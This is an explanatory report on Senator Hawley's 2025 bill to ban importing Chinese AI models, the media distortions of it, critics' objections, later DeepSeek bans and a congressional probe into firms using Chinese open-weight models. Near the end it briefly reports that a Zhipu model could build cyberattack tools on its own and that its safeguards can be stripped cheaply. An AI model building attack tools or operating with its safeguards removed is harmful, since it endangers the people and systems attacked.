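The claim came back almost four months after Hawley introduced the bill, when the French site L'EnerGeek published an article on 23 May that the news aggregator Ground News lists as *20 Years in Prison and 1 Million Euros* (2025). The fine in the bill is $1 million, so L'EnerGeek raised it by more than a tenth by changing the currency but not the number. The article called the bill "new", though it said only that downloading Chinese models "could soon" become a crime.

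Four days later, on 27 May, the science news site The Daily Galaxy ran a very similar headline with the words "Banned by Congress". Congress had banned nothing, and neither chamber had voted on the bill in the four months since its introduction. A hurried reporter in early February might have been unsure of the status of a bill introduced days before, but by late May a quick check of its record on Congress's website would have shown that it had not passed.

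Lawyers made mistakes that month too. A client alert from the American law firm McGuireWoods, *Hawley Proposes Bill Limiting American and Chinese Interaction on AI*, dates the bill to 4 February and describes it as a ban on "use". It calls the country concerned the "Republic of China", which is Taiwan's official name. It also quotes a definition of AI that does not appear in the bill, then criticises that definition as too broad.

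In an alert to clients, McGuireWoods said the $100 million fine applied to every part of the bill. The firm listed fines and the loss of contracts and food assistance among the penalties, but omitted the 20-year maximum prison sentence that had made the bill famous.

### How the wording changed

The table sets the main distortions beside what the bill's text supports.

| Change | Example | What the text supports |
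|---|---|---|
| "Could" became "would" | TechInformed: downloading R1 "would be illegal" | The bill bans "importation", which may or may not include downloads |
| Downloading became using | Cuthbertson: jail time for "using" the app | The import ban does not prohibit using a model that is already in the country |
| A bill became a law | Gizchina: "New US Laws"; Sina Finance: Congress had "enacted" a ban | One senator introduced a bill, which went to a committee |
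| The maximum became the expected sentence | Firstpost: "go to jail for 20 yrs" | Up to 20 years, and only for willful violations |
| The research fine became an import fine | FOX 10 Phoenix: $100 million for "using or importing" | The $100 million fine is for banned research and transfers of research |
| "Introduced" became "set aside" | Futurism: the bill "was tabled", so it may have lost steam | The bill went to the Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it |

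## What happened to the bill, and what has Washington done about Chinese AI since?

Hawley's bill seems to have made no progress since 29 January 2025, when he introduced it and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. In July 2026, AIP still listed no co-sponsors and no further action. A U.S. Senate bill record from April 2026 also showed no related bills, which suggests that nobody had introduced a matching version in the House or a successor in the Senate.

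The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. In early December 2026, about four weeks remained for the committee to approve it, both chambers to pass it and the president to sign it. Supporters could instead attach its text to a larger bill, such as the U.S. Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which reached the Senate calendar in June. Both routes look very unlikely to succeed, since the bill attracted no co-sponsors in its first eighteen months. Hawley could introduce the same text in the next Congress, but it would get a new number and have to start again.

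In September 2026, Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on a different AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

### What critics said

Digital rights lawyers and AI researchers criticised the bill within two weeks of its introduction. There is no evidence that they stopped it.

Hawley said he wanted to keep the American economy ahead by "cutting China off from American ingenuity" and ending what he saw as subsidies for the Chinese Communist Party's innovation. Gupta and Reddie accepted that concerns about China's military and government use of AI were legitimate, but they argued that the bill would hurt American research more than it helped.

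Much of the criticism was about publishing. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the bill's wording was deliberately vague and worried that it could be used against researchers who post papers online "knowing they will be downloaded by people in China", CoinGeek reported. Such researchers would have had a decent defence against the research ban, because it covered only information sent "directly" to China or to a Chinese organisation. The export ban would have been more dangerous. Gupta and Reddie argued that an American who put AI code on a public website would have exported it if a Chinese company downloaded it.

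Under a 1985 presidential directive, basic research that scientists intend to publish is generally free of export restrictions. Gupta and Reddie warned that the bill would end that protection. The Commerce Department might have restored it through regulations or licences, but the bill did not require it to.

A strict export rule would also have been easier for large companies to comply with. They can check who downloads their code, while a start-up or a university laboratory often can't afford to. Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation similarly argued that restricting publication would strengthen proprietary AI at the expense of open projects. According to Neowin, Walsh also told 404 Media that the bill would "interfere with efforts at AI accountability" because it could obstruct proposed transparency laws. A company could hardly publish details of its models if doing so were an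 illegal export.

The research ban would have affected a lot of existing work. By Gupta and Reddie's figures, 19 percent of American AI papers have a Chinese co-author, while 10 percent of Chinese AI papers have an American one. This suggests that a ban would have disrupted a larger share of American research than of Chinese. Every joint paper counts for both countries, so if the two percentages cover the same set of papers, the gap only means that China publishes nearly twice as many. It doesn't support Gupta and Reddie's conclusion that Americans seek out Chinese co-authors more often than the reverse.

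Gupta and Reddie also wrote that the bill would make past collaborations "retroactively" problematic. This seems overstated, because the Constitution forbids Congress from punishing conduct that was legal at the time. But researchers with a joint paper in progress would have had to stop work on it as soon as the bill became law.

The bill also put American companies' laboratories in China at risk. Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, for example, produced the Swin Transformer, an image-recognition model whose paper won a top prize at a leading AI conference. Gupta and Reddie attributed this risk to the investment ban, but the ban on conducting AI research in China would more clearly have closed such laboratories.

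Gupta and Reddie asked whether, under the bill, an American university could be liable for "aiding and abetting" Chinese research if it had trained Chinese students who later returned home. Many doctoral students keep working with their former universities after they graduate to finish papers. If Chinese students had to cut those ties, they might choose to study elsewhere, and the United States would lose people who often want to stay.

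The main disagreement is about who gains more from these exchanges. Hawley thought China does, and a supporter of the bill could say that it is worth losing some joint papers to stop helping a rival. Gupta and Reddie replied with the example of MindSpore, a Chinese alternative to PyTorch that its developers have tuned for Huawei's AI chips. They argued that if the same engineers had worked on PyTorch, everyone's hardware would have benefited. This shows that the United States loses something by separating, but not that it loses more than it would gain by slowing China down. Hawley does not appear to have answered these critics in public.

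The bill would also have been hard to enforce. Gupta and Reddie called the Justice and Commerce Department teams that would have policed it in places like Silicon Valley and Boston "threadbare", and noted that the government was short of AI experts and was cutting staff. They feared that the law would be a "paper tiger". Weak enforcement would have made prosecution of a hobbyist even less likely, though a university or a large company might have obeyed the law anyway because it had more to lose.

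They also predicted that the bill was unlikely to pass "without heavy modifications". So far they have been right.

### Bans on government use

While the bill sat in committee, state and federal officials put much narrower restrictions on DeepSeek. Most of these apply to government-owned computers or government-funded work.

Within weeks of R1's release, New York and Virginia joined Texas in banning DeepSeek from official devices, and lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills to ban Chinese AI models more generally from such devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Virginia's order also bars "any person" from downloading or using DeepSeek's AI over the state's wireless networks. That could include a visitor using guest Wi-Fi in a state office, but it doesn't cover people using their own Wi-Fi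 at home.

In the US Senate, the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act (S. 765) proposed a similar rule for federal agencies. It would give the White House budget office 60 days to write standards for removing DeepSeek from agencies' systems, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. The bill covers the DeepSeek "application" and any successor app or service from High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, so it is unclear whether an agency could still run R1's weights on its own servers.

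Congress closed that gap for the military with the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the annual law that sets defence policy. It became law on 18 December 2025, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Section 1532, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, gave the Defense Department 30 days to remove "any artificial intelligence" developed by DeepSeek or High-Flyer from its systems and devices. It also covers AI from companies that High-Flyer funds or owns at least 20 percent of. Defence contractors may not use any of this AI to perform their contracts. The section contains no prison term, and an engineer at a defence contractor could still run R1 at home as a hobby.

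The Secretary of Defense can waive the ban case by case, for purposes such as scientific research, security testing and counterterrorism.

Some summaries make section 1532 sound broader than it is. *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), from the law firm WilmerHale, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* both describe it as a ban on AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In the text, the automatic ban applies only to DeepSeek, High-Flyer and High-Flyer's affiliates. For other companies from those countries, the secretary only has to "consider" issuing guidance. *AI supply chain and security*, from the law firm Freshfields, is closer to the text and says that the provisions mainly target "one corporate family". It adds that the act has similar rules for contractors who work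 for intelligence agencies.

The same act also restricts investment, which was one of Hawley's aims. It includes the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which forbids Americans from knowingly making certain investments in "prohibited technology", according to the Association of American Universities' *NDAA 2026 Provisions of Note*. WilmerHale lists AI among the technologies covered. This is the closest any part of Hawley's plan has come to becoming law, but the idea did not start with him, since the Biden administration already had a rule against some American investment in Chinese AI.

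Senators have also returned to Hawley's complaint about exports. In August 2026, Republican Jon Husted and Democrat Mark Warner introduced four bills to tighten export controls, protect American technology from spies and track China's progress in AI, according to Prokerala's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026). One would require the government to assess China's chips, data centres and models every year, along with its attempts to evade export controls.

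Civilian agencies got their own DeepSeek ban in 2026. The Department of Homeland Security issued the order on 24 July but did not publish it until October, according to *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026). It requires agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove the ones they have. It also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), so a software company that builds a tool on R1 could lose its federal customers. Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order does not apply to their national security systems.

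The department used a 2018 act that lets the government exclude risky suppliers from its purchases, so it did not need a new law. *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (The Korea Times, 2026) points out that the order does not stop private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek.

Some members of Congress want to go further, though still only within the government. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, has proposed a No Adversarial AI Act, which would keep AI models from all "foreign adversary" countries out of federal systems. The bill had not passed when he welcomed the Homeland Security order in the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

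### American companies now rely on Chinese models

These bans leave private companies free to use Chinese AI, and many do. On 20 November 2026 Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, published the results of a seven-month investigation. According to their press release, the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), they examined how American companies were using Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in their products.

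The chairmen focused on the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day.

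DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months. If Hawley's bill had been in force, some of those downloads might have been crimes.

Three companies are too few to show how common this is across the economy, and the investigators chose ones they already had reason to ask about. But the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that Chinese models were "already widely used" and that much of the use was hard to track. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so spending figures would not reveal their use of the models. A company can also adapt and rename a model, then build it into a product whose buyers never learn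 where the model came from.

Hawley's original complaint about money and data flowing to China doesn't apply well to this kind of use, and the committees accepted that running the models on American servers substantially reduces the risk to data. The chairmen had other worries, including that Chinese developers could change their licences or withhold their best models once American companies relied on them. They compared this to the case of Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap telecoms equipment spread through American networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

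The other worry was hacking. According to the committees, an American AI company reported in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. It was about as good at this as Mythos Preview, an American model whose developer had considered it too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can download Zhipu's model, and removing its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

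These are more direct reasons to keep Chinese models out of the country than any Hawley gave in 2025, yet the chairmen recommended much milder measures than an import ban. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that their proposals include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would help with the tracing problem that Gupta and Reddie raised about Hawley's bill. None of the proposals Smalley lists would punish a private person for downloading a model.

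The chairmen also want the government to support American open-weight models, because they found that no American developer matched Chinese developers on both price and performance. A ban on Chinese models would have left companies like DoorDash to choose between a more expensive model and a worse one.
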